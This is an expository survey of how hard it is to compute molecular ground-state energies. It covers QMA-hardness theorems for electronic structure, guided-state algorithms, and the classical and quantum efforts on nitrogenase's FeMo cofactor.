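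A quantum computer can solve this problem if it can prepare the guiding state efficiently and $\delta$ is not too small. It measures the energy of the guiding state as Arthur did with Merlin's proof. Each measurement gives the ground-state energy with probability at least $\delta$ and a higher energy otherwise, so the computer repeats the preparation and measurement many times and takes the lowest result. If $\delta = 0.1$, all 44 runs in a set of 44 miss the ground state about 1% of the time.

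A classical computer can also solve the problem if the required precision is a constant fraction of the energy scale. It applies a polynomial in $H$ of degree $k$ that suppresses energies above the threshold, then estimates how much of the guiding state survives. Each row of $H$ has polynomially many nonzero entries, so following every path through $k$ applications of $H$ takes polynomial time if $k$ is fixed. The required $k$ grows roughly as one over the precision. At a precision of 1% of the energy scale, $k$ is the same for every system size, but at a precision of $1/n$ it grows with $n$, and the number of paths becomes exponential. The computer must also be able to sample configurations from the guiding state and look up their amplitudes.

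Chemical accuracy is finer than this threshold. It is about one part in 24,000 of the total energy for a single carbon atom, and the fraction shrinks as molecules grow. The guided problem is BQP-hard at such inverse-polynomial precision, so an efficient classical algorithm for all instances could be used to simulate any quantum computer efficiently.

The first hardness proofs used guiding states that were convenient for the proof. Waite and colleagues asked whether the problem becomes easier with the kinds of states that physicists actually use. They proved that it remains BQP-hard for four families:

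- fixed-weight states, in which every configuration has the same number of ones, as when the number of electrons is fixed;
- matrix product states;
- Gaussian states, which describe non-interacting fermions and include the Hartree–Fock states;
- Fendley states, which come from solvable spin models that contain non-interacting fermions in disguise.

Their proofs start from the history state of an ordinary quantum computation, without a proof from Merlin. Letting the circuit idle before its first gate makes part of this state easy to describe. If $M$ idle steps precede $T$ gates, the qubits are still in their starting state at $M+1$ of the $M+T+1$ clock times. A superposition of just those times has a squared overlap of $(M+1)/(M+T+1)$ with the history state, which is about 0.9 for $M = 9T$. This superposition is the guide, and it has a high overlap with the ground state but contains no information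 about the result of the computation.

Waite and colleagues also proved that the guided problem is BQP-complete for the Hubbard model of electrons on square and triangular lattices, with or without local magnetic fields. They point out that a state with a short description cannot always be prepared efficiently, although earlier papers had assumed it could. A good guide may also be hard to find, because finding the Gaussian state with the lowest energy is NP-complete, in line with Schuch and Verstraete's result for Hartree–Fock.

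If every local Hamiltonian had a suitable guiding state that could be prepared from a short classical description, Merlin could send that description instead of a quantum state, and QMA would equal QCMA. Most theorists doubt that the two classes are equal, so they expect the hardest Hamiltonians to have no such guiding state. Whether actual molecules have one is an empirical question. For iron–sulfur clusters, the overlaps between simple guesses and the ground state have turned out to be small.

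### Weakly correlated molecules

Even for an easy molecule, the overlap of the Hartree–Fock state with the ground state shrinks exponentially with size. If each of 100 separate fragments has an overlap of 0.95, the whole has an overlap of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Leimkuhler, Kronenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling*, avoid this loss by using the spectral gap. They make three assumptions about a molecule described by $n$ spin-orbitals:

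- The Hartree–Fock calculation converges in a time that grows as a low power of $n$.
- Let $H^{(0)}$ be the Hartree–Fock approximation to the Hamiltonian and $H^{(1)}$ the full Hamiltonian. Every mixture $(1-s)H^{(0)} + sH^{(1)}$, with $s$ between 0 and 1, has a spectral gap of at least $\Delta$, which does not depend on $n$.
- In a fixed type of basis set, the energy scale of the Hamiltonian grows in proportion to $n$.

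The quantum computer prepares the Hartree–Fock state and then slowly changes the Hamiltonian from $H^{(0)}$ to $H^{(1)}$. If the change is slow compared with the gap, the state follows the ground state throughout. Leimkuhler and colleagues proved that a time of about $n/\Delta^2$ is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The computer then obtains the energy from how the final state evolves in time, as in Arthur's check.

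For a fixed accuracy, the total number of operations grows roughly as $n^{4.8}$. Simulating one short time step takes about $n^2$ gates, and the number of steps is proportional to the duration, about $n$, times the combined size of the terms in the Hamiltonian, about $n^{1.8}$. This scaling is only partly proven, because the powers 2 and 1.8 come from calculations on particular molecules, and 1.8 was the best case. The exponent 4.8 also applies only in the limit of increasingly high-order formulas for splitting up the time evolution. It is 5.5 with a fourth-order formula and 6.2 with a second-order one. However, the error bounds behind these figures are known to be very pessimistic.

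The gap assumption matters most, and Leimkuhler and colleagues tested it on helical chains of alanine, an amino acid. The energy difference between the highest filled and lowest empty Hartree–Fock orbitals fell from 14.32 electronvolts for one unit to 9.32 for 16, 8.76 for 32 and 8.50 for 64, so it appears to level off. With a simple model of the surrounding water, it stayed between 14.45 and 14.67 electronvolts for chains of 4 to 64 units. The assumption concerns a different gap, the spectral gap, which must stay open at every value of $s$. Leimkuhler and colleagues therefore also followed the gap along the path from $H^{(0)}$ to $H^{(1)}$, including for a single alanine unit, and found no point where it closed. They cite earlier calculations on nitrogen in which the gap shrank as the bond stretched, and could be smallest partway along the path.

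Chemists already routinely compute the energies of such molecules with CCSD(T), a coupled-cluster method. It starts from the Hartree–Fock configuration and adds the effects of moving one or two electrons at a time to empty orbitals, with an estimate for three. The work grows as $n^7$, so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies it by 128, compared with about 28 for the quantum algorithm's $n^{4.8}$. The quantum algorithm would therefore offer a polynomial speedup on molecules most of which chemists can already handle. If the three assumptions hold, it also guarantees that the error in the energy stays below the chosen limit, whereas CCSD(T) has no guarantee of chemical accuracy. Mathematicians have derived error bounds for CCSD(T), but nobody has proved how those bounds improve with more computing time.

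## 2021 to 2026: hardness proofs for electrons in molecules

Chemists had an obvious objection to the 2009 theorem. Its hard instances need a magnetic field that differs from one electron to the next, and no molecule is in such a field. Separating the energies of an electron's two spin directions by one hartree takes a field of about 235,000 tesla. The strongest continuous laboratory magnets reach about 45 tesla, and they cannot vary their field from atom to atom.

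Without the field, two molecules with the same number of electrons differ only in the charges and positions of their nuclei, which is four numbers per nucleus. Restrictions like this can make a hard problem easy. For example, the Ising model on a planar lattice is easy to solve when there is no field. The Coulomb problem might have been easy for a similar reason.

### Couplings instead of fields

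In *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*, circulated in 2021 and published in 2022, O'Gorman, Irani, Whitfield and Fefferman removed the need for a magnetic field. They started from the antiferromagnetic Heisenberg model, which Piddock and Montanaro had shown to be QMA-complete in 2015. In that model, the coupling strengths $J_{ij}$ encode the problem instance, so no field is needed.

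The next step, from the Heisenberg model to the Hubbard model, was already part of Schuch and Verstraete's *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007). It gives neighboring spins a coupling of about $4t^2/U$, so to produce a coupling $J_{ij}$ one sets the hopping strength between sites $i$ and $j$ to

$$t_{ij} = \tfrac12\sqrt{J_{ij}\,U}.$$

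For two sites the exact coupling is $\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{U^2+16t^2} - U\big)$. With $J = 1$ and $U = 100$, the hopping strength is 5 and the exact coupling is 0.990, an error of 1%. With $U = 10{,}000$ the error is 0.01%. A large system has many bonds, and their combined error must stay well below the promise gap, so $U$ has to grow as a power of the system's size.

The coupling depends on the square of $t_{ij}$, so it is antiferromagnetic whatever the sign of the hopping. This let O'Gorman and colleagues prove that the Hubbard model on general graphs is QMA-hard even if every hopping term has the same sign. This matters for the next step because the simplest overlapping orbitals produce hopping terms of only one sign.

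### Encoding the instance in the orbitals

The fixed-basis problem takes as input a number of electrons, a list of orbitals and two thresholds $a < b$ that differ by at least one over a polynomial in the input size. The question is whether the lowest energy the electrons can have in those orbitals is below $a$ or above $b$. The coefficients $h_{pq}$ and $h_{pqrs}$ cannot be chosen freely, because they must be the kinetic and Coulomb integrals of the listed orbitals. O'Gorman and colleagues set the external potential to zero, so that there are no nuclei, and encode the Hubbard model entirely in the shapes of the orbitals.

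The orbitals are superpositions of Gaussians, functions of the form $e^{-\alpha r^2}$ around some center, where a larger $\alpha$ means a narrower orbital. Chemists use Gaussians all the time because their integrals have closed formulas. Two of them are enough to show how a distance becomes a coupling. An electron in a single Gaussian has a kinetic energy of $3\alpha/2$ in atomic units, and two electrons in the same Gaussian repel each other with energy $U = 2\sqrt{\alpha/\pi}$. Two Gaussians at a distance $d$ overlap slightly. Once a small correction has made them orthogonal, an electron hops between them with strength

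$$t \approx \frac{\alpha^2 d^2}{2}\,e^{-\alpha d^2/2}.$$

The atomic unit of length is the bohr, about half an ångström, or roughly the radius of a hydrogen atom. For $\alpha = 10{,}000$ and $d = 0.048$ bohr, $U$ is about 113 hartrees, $t$ is about 1.1 and the coupling $4t^2/U$ is about 0.046. Moving the two Gaussians 10% farther apart divides the coupling by about 86. Small changes in distance can thus produce the wide range of coupling strengths in the Heisenberg instances.

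Coulomb repulsion also has effects that the Hubbard model leaves out. Electrons in different orbitals repel each other at any distance, but this adds the same constant to every low-energy state as long as each orbital holds exactly one electron. Repulsion between overlapping orbitals also favors parallel spins, which works against the intended coupling. In the example, this effect is millions of times weaker than the coupling because the Gaussians are so narrow. As they narrow, kinetic energy grows in proportion to $\alpha$ but repulsion grows only in proportion to $\sqrt\alpha$, so hopping dominates.

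A compact orbital has room for only a few close neighbors, which makes a graph with many edges hard to build. An orbital that is a superposition of Gaussians in several places can have more neighbors. To couple every pair among ten orbitals, each orbital can be a superposition of nine Gaussians far apart, one for each partner. The 90 Gaussians then form 45 close pairs, and the distance within each pair sets the coupling between two orbitals.

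The problem also belongs to QMA, by the argument given earlier for a finite basis set, so it is QMA-complete. O'Gorman and colleagues also proved that finding the lowest Hartree–Fock energy in a fixed basis is NP-complete. Both results end the hope that coefficients computed from real Coulomb integrals might have some hidden regularity that makes every instance easy.

### Why a critic could blame the basis

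Chemists choose a basis set to approximate the continuous equation, but the basis in this proof approximates it poorly. An electron in a Gaussian with $\alpha = 10{,}000$ has a kinetic energy of 15,000 hartrees, compared with 0.5 in a hydrogen atom, only because the basis contains no wider orbital for it to spread into.

These instances become trivial with a complete basis. No nucleus attracts the electrons, so they can lower their energy by spreading out and moving apart. In a box of side $L$, their kinetic energy falls as $1/L^2$ and their repulsion as $1/L$, so the lowest energy approaches zero as $L$ grows, for any number of electrons. The correct answer in continuous space is therefore the same for all instances, and they are hard only because the finite basis in the input confines the electrons.

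In Schuch and Verstraete's proof, by contrast, the potential holds the electrons in its wells and determines the orbitals. O'Gorman and colleagues acknowledged that their basis is artificial. They left open whether the problem stays hard if the basis must be good, if it is complete, or if the electrons move in the field of fixed nuclei.

### Unit charges in continuous space

An internal OpenAI model settled the last two of these questions together. Its paper, *QMA-hardness of continuum Coulomb energy with unit nuclear charges*, is dated September 24, 2026, and the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as number 275. According to Leimkuhler and colleagues, the paper proves that estimating the ground-state energy is QMA-hard for arbitrary arrangements of the nuclei, without reference to a finite basis.

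The Hamiltonian is the electronic one from the start, with every nuclear charge $z_m$ equal to 1. An instance consists only of the positions $R_1, \dots, R_K$ of the nuclei, the number of electrons and the thresholds. It has no adjustable field, coupling or orbital, so the positions must encode the checking circuit. Since nuclei of charge 1 are a special case, the problem with arbitrary nuclear charges is at least as hard.

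OpenAI released the paper on October 6 along with hundreds of other results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the 372 results.

Childs, Gosset and Webb (2015) had already shown, in *The Bose-Hubbard Model is QMA-complete*, that geometry alone can encode a computation in a simpler model. The model describes bosons, particles whose wavefunction stays the same when two of them trade places. The bosons hop between the vertices of a graph and repel each other when they share a vertex, and the choice of graph encodes the instance. Childs and colleagues encoded the history of a computation in the states with at most one boson on each vertex.

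Bosons in continuous space would probably not be enough for QMA-hardness. In free space, kinetic energy favors wavefunctions that keep the same sign everywhere, and nothing prevents bosons from having one, so their ground state has no negative amplitudes. Problems with such ground states generally fall in StoqMA, which most theorists expect to be smaller than QMA. This argument doesn't apply to the graph model, whose hopping terms have the opposite sign from ordinary kinetic energy, or to electrons, whose wavefunction must change sign when two of them trade places.

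The title refers to hardness, and completeness would also require a proof that the problem is in QMA. It is easy to show that Merlin cannot cheat Arthur by choosing a bad finite set of functions. Any state built from such a set is also a state of the continuous system, so its energy cannot be below the true ground-state energy. The proof must also show that polynomially many qubits can hold a state close enough to the ground state. The wavefunction has corners where two particles meet, but they are mild enough that a grid with polynomially fine spacing should suffice.

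### How much precision the theorem demands

Chemical accuracy is a fixed error, whereas hardness proofs based on history states produce promise gaps that shrink as the system grows. With unit charges, multiplying the Hamiltonian by a large number cannot remove this mismatch, because nature fixes the size of every term. Leimkuhler and colleagues nevertheless cite the theorem for a constant-error version of the problem.

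Copying a system connects the two requirements. If $M$ copies are placed so far apart that they hardly affect each other, the total energy is $M$ times that of one copy, and the promise gap, which is the difference between the thresholds, also grows by a factor of $M$. If the gap for $n$ atoms is $1/n^3$ hartree, $n^3$ copies raise it to one hartree and contain $n^4$ atoms in total, which is still a polynomial number.

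This works only if the electrons divide evenly among the copies. They do if the energy is a convex function of the number of electrons, meaning that $N$ electrons in one copy never have more energy than the average for $N-1$ and $N+1$. Physicists had conjectured for decades that this always holds for electrons attracted by nuclei, until Di Marino, Lewin and Nenna (2024) found a counterexample. In a system of six widely separated nuclei with small fractional charges, three electrons have more energy than the average for two and four. Six electrons shared by two distant copies of this system would therefore split into two and four rather than three and three.

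No real nucleus has a fractional charge, and requiring unit charges excludes this particular counterexample. For separate hydrogen atoms, the even division of electrons has the lowest energy, because removing an electron from one atom takes 0.5 hartree and attaching it to another releases only about 0.03.

For $n = 100$ there are a million copies, so knowing their total energy to within 1 kilocalorie per mole means knowing each copy's energy to within a millionth of that. Chemists studying a molecule don't need the total energy of a million separate copies so precisely. A fixed total error is a realistic requirement when they compare two states of one large object, such as a protein with and without a drug attached, though the error allowed per atom still shrinks as the object grows.

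### What the distance between two protons controls

Each hydrogen atom has a nucleus of charge 1 and one electron, so a pair of them is the simplest example of spins whose coupling depends on nuclear positions. When the atoms are far apart, the state with opposite spins lies below the states with parallel spins by about

$$1.64\,R^{5/2}e^{-2R}$$

hartrees, where $R$ is the distance in bohrs. At 5.6 bohrs, or 3 ångströms, this is already down to chemical accuracy. At 10 bohrs it is about a millionth of a hartree, and each further 1.3 bohrs divides it by roughly ten. A coupling of one over a polynomial therefore requires a distance that grows only as the logarithm of the system's size. An encoding that relied on such couplings could keep its atoms within a few ångströms of their neighbors, but it would have to resolve extremely small energies.

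It would also need the nuclei placed to within about 0.006 bohr to set the coupling to within 1% at 10 bohrs. Protons are too light to stay that still. In an ordinary hydrogen molecule, the distance between the two nuclei fluctuates by about 0.17 bohr even at absolute zero, nearly thirty times that tolerance.

Weak couplings can also be smaller than effects that do not depend on spin. At 10 bohrs, the van der Waals attraction between two hydrogen atoms is about six times as strong as the spin coupling. The attraction shifts all the spin states almost equally, so it is no obstacle in principle. But a Karp reduction has to output the thresholds $a$ and $b$, so it must calculate such shifts efficiently and more precisely than the promise gap. The closed formulas for Gaussians make this straightforward in the fixed-basis proof. In continuous space, there is no exact formula for even a few interacting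 electrons, and a proof has to bound every error separately.

A proof with real nuclei also cannot fit a complicated graph into space by putting one orbital in nine places at once, because the attraction of the nuclei determines the orbitals. An electron on an isolated proton stays within a few bohrs of it, so a graph with many long-range connections has to be converted into an arrangement in which every strong interaction is between near neighbors.

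### Nuclei that cannot move

The fixed-basis theorem answered the objection about magnetic fields, and the continuum theorem answers the one about the basis. A chemist can still object that the nuclei are fixed in place. The problem allows any nuclear positions, even those where the forces on the nuclei don't balance. Two hydrogen atoms let go 10 bohrs apart would drift together and form a molecule, releasing 0.17 hartree, more than a hundred thousand times their spin coupling at the original distance.

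The Born–Oppenheimer approximation adds to the difficulty because it fixes the nuclei and so omits their vibrational energy, which is about 0.01 hartree for a hydrogen molecule in its lowest state. If an instance depends on energy differences of a millionth of a hartree, the fixed-nuclei problem can be hard at a precision where it no longer describes the real molecule.

Letting the nuclei move would also remove most of the input. Suppose the input is only the number of atoms of each element, and the problem is to find the lowest energy over all arrangements. For a fixed list of elements, the number of possible inputs grows only polynomially with the number of atoms. *Computational Complexity and Energy Landscapes of Coulomb Crystals* (2026) works out the consequences of having so few inputs for classical ions that repel each other in a fixed trap. A table of good arrangements for each number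 of ions has polynomial length, and an algorithm given the table only has to look up the answer.

If that search problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm with a table of this kind. The polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes above NP that theorists believe are all different, would then collapse to its second level. In a pinned version of the ion problem, the prescribed positions of the sites supply the varying data. The same counting argument applies to electrons and free nuclei, so finding the lowest energy of a given collection of atoms cannot be NP-hard in the usual sense unless the hierarchy collapses. The argument does not rule out hardness of Gottesman and Irani's kind, in which the digits of a particle number encode the instance.

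However, most molecules chemists care about are not the lowest-energy arrangement of their atoms. Sugar and oxygen would release energy by turning into water and carbon dioxide, yet sugar keeps for years because a barrier separates the two arrangements. A question that also specifies which atoms are bonded to which has exponentially many versions for $n$ atoms, so the table argument no longer applies. A hardness proof would then have to place the nuclei at a local minimum of the energy that is deep enough to hold them there. Hydrogen alone is poorly suited to this because each atom normally forms only one bond. Heavier nuclei such as carbon could provide a rigid framework, but bond lengths and angles limit the positions it offers.

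Leimkuhler and colleagues point out that different restrictions on the arrangement of the nuclei lead to very different materials, and that the difficulty of the energy problem can vary accordingly. The table below lists the feature that encodes the problem instance in each theorem, because a theorem applies only to real systems that have that feature.

| Theorem | System | Where the instance is encoded | What remains artificial |
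|---|---|---|---|
| Schuch and Verstraete | Electrons in continuous space, in identical wells | Magnetic field at each site | Enormous fields that vary from site to site |
| Childs and colleagues | Bosons hopping on a graph | Choice of graph | Hopping with the opposite sign from ordinary kinetic energy; graphs that need not fit into space |
| O'Gorman and colleagues, first step | Electrons in a Hubbard model on a general graph | Hopping strengths | Finely adjusted strengths; graphs that need not fit into space |
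| O'Gorman and colleagues, second step | Electrons with Coulomb repulsion in a fixed basis | Shapes of the orbitals | No nuclei; a basis that prevents the electrons from spreading out |
| OpenAI's continuum theorem | Electrons and nuclei of charge 1 in continuous space | Positions of the nuclei | Nuclei pinned at prescribed points; an allowed error per atom that shrinks with size |

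## 2017 to 2026: how hard real molecules have proved to compute

The hardness theorems do not show how many real molecules are difficult to compute, so evidence on that has to come from calculations. For the past decade, the most prominent test case has been the FeMo cofactor of nitrogenase, an enzyme in soil bacteria that converts nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which plants can use. The reaction takes place at the cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulfur atoms and one carbon atom. The individual steps of the reaction are still largely unknown.

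Markus Reiher and four colleagues proposed the cofactor as a target for quantum computers in *Elucidating reaction mechanisms on quantum computers* (2017). They argued that a quantum computer could make such problems tractable and estimated in detail what it would need. Its task would be to find the ground-state energy of a 54-orbital model to chemical accuracy. Storing a state of this model takes 108 qubits.

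The 54-orbital model turned out to be easy to solve. Garnet Chan, a chemist at Caltech, recounts in *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (Quantum Frontiers) that a laptop could find its ground state in a few hours with standard methods. That ground state had no unpaired electrons, whereas each iron atom in the real cofactor has four or five. In 2019 Chan's group published a replacement model with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which takes 152 qubits and has more than $10^{35}$ configurations. Most later estimates use the replacement.

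### Two conditions for an exponential advantage

Many papers had suggested that quantum computers would be exponentially faster than classical ones at finding molecular ground-state energies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this in *Evaluating the evidence for exponential quantum advantage in ground-state quantum chemistry*. The 18 authors included Chan and quantum computing researchers from Google and Amazon. They pointed out that an exponential advantage requires two things of the same molecules. A quantum computer must prepare a good approximation to the ground state in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the molecule, and the best classical methods must take exponentially growing time to reach the same accuracy. These conditions are in tension, because whatever makes a good starting state easy to find may also make the energy easy to compute classically.

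Lee and colleagues tested the first condition on iron–sulfur clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms, including the FeMo cofactor, using models of up to 40, 72 and 154 qubits respectively. For each cluster they computed the best single configuration's weight (its squared overlap with the ground state). In some cases they chose the orbitals using the computed ground state, which makes the weight as large as possible. The weight still fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, to about $10^{-7}$ for the FeMo cofactor. A quantum computer that starts from this configuration measures the ground-state energy about once in ten million runs, which would take more than 1,000 years at an hour per run. Combining configurations into a state of definite total spin raised the weights, but they still fell exponentially.

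The other standard way to prepare the ground state is to start from a simpler Hamiltonian and change it slowly into the real one. For a 24-qubit model of the two-iron cluster, the estimated preparation time varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting Hamiltonian. The obvious choice, the mean-field Hamiltonian with the lowest energy, made preparation slower than the energy measurement that follows it. Preparation became the faster step only when the starting Hamiltonian included the interactions among 20 of the 24 qubits, and solving that Hamiltonian classically is nearly as much work as solving the original.

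A more accurate classical calculation might supply a better starting state. Suppose a cluster consists of $n$ similar fragments, and the approximate state of each has a weight of $1 - I$. The weight of the whole is then about $(1-I)^n$, which stays above 30% for four or more fragments if $I$ is $1/n$. Lee and colleagues found that the classical effort needed to reduce $I$ for a two-iron fragment grows only as a power of $1/I$. The energy error also falls as a power of $I$. If larger clusters behave the same way, a classical calculation that can supply a good starting state can also reach the desired energy without a quantum computer.

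### How classical errors fall with effort

Classical methods such as coupled cluster take polynomial time for a fixed level of approximation, but they do not guarantee a particular error. The second condition therefore depends on how fast the error falls as computing time increases. For a fixed total error, the error allowed per atom shrinks as a molecule grows. If computing time grew exponentially with the inverse of the error per atom, it would therefore also grow exponentially with the size of the molecule.

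Lee and colleagues found no such growth in four families of examples:

- For a nitrogen molecule, the error of coupled-cluster calculations fell roughly as a power of the computing time.
- For hydrocarbon chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms, a version of CCSD(T) that ignores weak correlations between distant electrons took time nearly proportional to the length of the chain. In chains of up to 20 carbons, its error per carbon, judged against measured heats of formation, stayed constant.
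- For the Heisenberg model on cubes of up to 1,000 sites, a PEPS calculation took nearly the same time per site at every size, with nearly the same relative error.
- For the two-dimensional Hubbard model on lattices of up to 16 by 4 sites, the error per site fell as a power of the bond dimension and depended only weakly on the lattice size.

They concluded that evidence for an exponential advantage across chemistry "has yet to be found", though individual molecules might still show one. They also left open the possibility of polynomial speedups, which can be very useful in practice.

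These examples vary in strength as evidence. The first covers one small molecule at its normal bond length, and the extension to larger systems assumes a gas of separate nitrogen molecules. In the cubic Heisenberg model, it was not possible to determine how the error falls with computational effort because larger bond dimensions required too much computation. All four examples cover a limited range of sizes, over which a slowly growing exponential can look like a power law.

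An appendix to the preprint *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) answers the objection that some molecules remain out of reach for every classical method. A molecule can be out of reach even if the classical effort grows only polynomially with size, because that effort can still be too great for present computers. Establishing an exponential advantage would require showing that the classical effort grows exponentially and that the quantum effort does not.

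### Sorting 78,750 configurations

In January 2026 Chan's group estimated the ground-state energy of the 76-orbital model to about chemical accuracy on classical computers. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, found that the model has many competing low-energy states, most of which are simple individually. The main difficulty is identifying the lowest one.

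The candidates differ in how the spins and charges of the iron atoms are arranged. Three of the seven irons have spins opposite to the other four, which allows 35 arrangements. For each of these, there are 18 ways to choose which three irons carry an extra electron, and each extra electron can occupy any of five orbitals. This gives $35 \times 18 \times 5^3 = 78{,}750$ configurations.

Zhai and colleagues ran a fast Hartree–Fock calculation from each of them. They kept the best 24 for each spin arrangement, 840 in all, and ranked those using coupled cluster with single and double excitations. They then added triple excitations for the best of these. They applied the most accurate treatment to only three candidates, whose energies were all within chemical accuracy of one another.

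The final energy comes from the density matrix renormalization group, which works poorly for highly entangled states, and coupled cluster, which works poorly when the ground state is far from the method's starting configuration. For one of the candidates, extrapolating each method to its exact limit gave −22,140.4101 and −22,140.4111 hartrees, a difference of 0.6 kilocalories per mole. No theory guarantees these extrapolations, so Zhai and colleagues also give a more cautious uncertainty of ±1.25 kilocalories per mole. The largest renormalization group calculation gave a strict upper bound on the true energy, about 8.8 kilocalories per mole above the extrapolated value, and most of that gap depends on the extrapolation.

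The calculation also changes the interpretation of the $10^{-7}$ weight from 2023. Zhai and colleagues found an overlap of up to 0.45 between a single configuration and their best state. They let spin-up and spin-down electrons occupy different orbitals and did not require the state to have a definite total spin.

A two-spin example shows why giving up definite total spin helps. The configuration with the first spin up and the second down has a weight of one half in the singlet and one half in a symmetric state. With more spins, the weight of such a configuration in any single state of definite total spin can become much smaller. But a calculation does not need to separate those states if their energies differ by less than chemical accuracy. The 0.45 is therefore an overlap with a group of states within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the ground state. A quantum computer could start from the same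 configuration, so not having to separate the states makes the problem easier for both classical and quantum computers.

In his 2024 Spiers Memorial Lecture, Chan had called the assumption behind such calculations the classical heuristic cost conjecture. It holds that classical methods converge to the ground state without exponential effort if they start from a suitable simple state. As he notes on Quantum Frontiers, finding that state is NP-hard in general, so the conjecture does not contradict the hardness theorems. For the FeMo cofactor, there were few enough candidate starting states to search. Their number grows exponentially with the number of metal atoms, so an exhaustive search would fail for much larger clusters. However, no enzyme cofactor has more transition metal atoms than this one.

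The result also does not yet explain how nitrogenase works. It concerns the resting state, before the reaction begins, and the usual proposal for the mechanism has eight intermediate steps. "We're not even close to achieving the holy grail of this," the MIT chemist Daniel Suess said in Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026). The 76-orbital model also leaves out many orbitals. Zhai and colleagues used a less computationally demanding method for a 404-orbital version and found the two lowest spin arrangements about 1.6 kilocalories per mole apart, but that method can misjudge such differences by about 5.

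### Current estimates for quantum computers

Quantum algorithms for the FeMo cofactor have improved greatly since 2017, but no existing quantum computer can run them. In the estimates below, nearly all of the qubits would be used for error correction. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) reduces an earlier estimate of 8.71 hours to 7.81 for a machine that uses the surface code, a standard error-correcting code. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) gives a far lower qubit count using cat qubits, which are designed so that one of the two kinds of qubit error almost never happens. Its authors work mainly at Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate for trapped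 ions.

| Calculation for the 76-orbital model | Machine | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, with extrapolation | Frontier supercomputer at full theoretical speed | Under a minute |
| Zhai and colleagues, without extrapolation | Frontier supercomputer at full theoretical speed | 22.9 hours |
| *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* | 4.37 million qubits with the surface code | 7.81 hours |
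| Koh and colleagues | 6.1 to 15.7 million trapped-ion qubits | 1.4 days |
| Kroell and colleagues | 7,462 cat qubits | 3.3 days |

The times for Frontier are idealized too. The extrapolated calculation actually used about 2.8 million core-hours, or roughly twelve days on 10,000 processor cores. The quantum estimates assume a good starting state, and the cat-qubit figure also assumes a bit-flip rate of about $10^{-16}$. For the 54-orbital model, allowing a rate of $10^{-11}$ raises the requirement from 6,808 cat qubits to about 12,100. Because of the classical result, Kroell and colleagues treat the cofactor as a benchmark for comparing quantum designs, not as a demonstration of quantum advantage.

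Koh and colleagues compared the costs of classical and quantum calculations for seven systems: the FeMo cofactor, two smaller iron–sulfur clusters, the drug-metabolizing enzyme cytochrome P450 and three models of ruthenium catalysts. Even if an hour on the entire quantum computer cost only \$7,000, which they consider optimistic, the classical calculation would be cheaper for six of the seven. For one ruthenium model with 100 electrons in 100 orbitals, the classical calculation took the equivalent of 30 days on a single processor core. The quantum calculation would take 4.8 days and cost about \$800,000.

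The exception was the FeMo cofactor, for which the comparison depends on the classical method and the extrapolation. The main classical method in the study, selected configuration interaction, builds a list of the most important configurations. After about 600 core-days and 76 million configurations, it still had to estimate a correction of 0.051 hartree, about 32 times chemical accuracy. Someone who had tried only this method might have concluded that the cofactor was intractable.

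### A converged calculation with the wrong answer

Classical methods can also fail without any sign of error. Koh and colleagues checked published renormalization group energies for cytochrome P450 and found one that was too high by at least 31.8 thousandths of a hartree, or about 20 kilocalories per mole. The model had only 25 electrons in 23 orbitals, a size at which chemists expect the method to be accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that such a calculation can pass a strict convergence test even when it has settled on a state above the ground state.

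Selected configuration interaction revealed the error by giving an upper bound on the ground-state energy that was lower than the published value. A new renormalization group calculation then agreed with the lower energy to within 0.5 millihartree. Because two classical methods could solve the molecule, the original failure is not evidence that it is hard to compute. The failure does weaken any claim of success that depends on a single method, and is a reason to value the agreement between two methods for the FeMo cofactor.

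A quantum computer could make the same mistake if its starting state comes from an incorrect calculation. Koh and colleagues took starting states of equal size from the correct and incorrect calculations and found that the states' squared overlaps with the reference ground state differed by more than ten orders of magnitude. With a good starting state, though, a quantum computer gives an energy with a known error, which Chan considers a real advantage over classical extrapolation.

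### The case for expecting a quantum advantage

James Whitfield, the first author of the 2012 review of complexity in electronic structure, doubts that the FeMo result will carry over to other molecules. He told Quanta Magazine that with twenty years of work "you can figure out that one system", but this does not show that the solution is transferable. The 78,750 configurations came from decades of research on how iron–sulfur clusters behave, and an unfamiliar catalyst might need a comparable effort. Chan replies that similar strategies have worked for clusters with two, four and eight metals. That supports the claim for iron–sulfur clusters, but other strongly correlated molecules need to be tested separately. Whitfield also expects the main quantum advantage to lie in simulating how molecules change over time, which ground-state calculations do not test.

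*Barriers to dequantization of near-term molecular electronic structure methods* (Leimkuhler and Whaley, 2026) presents the most developed theoretical argument. It covers quantum methods for strongly correlated molecules that write the ground state as a sum of several simpler states, such as matrix product states, each in its own set of orbitals. Finding the energy requires calculating the overlap between every pair of these states. A classical computer can handle a single matrix product state, but converting it to another state's orbitals can create far more entanglement than matrices of reasonable size can represent.

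Leimkuhler and Whaley proved that such conversions are universal for quantum computing if they act on suitable entangled groups of four qubits and one may select particular measurement outcomes. An efficient classical simulation of every such circuit would therefore collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Applying this to the overlaps requires further conjectures, including that typical conversions are as hard as the worst ones. Leimkuhler and Whaley see their results as support for the hypothesis that quantum computers can achieve a greater than polynomial advantage in chemistry.

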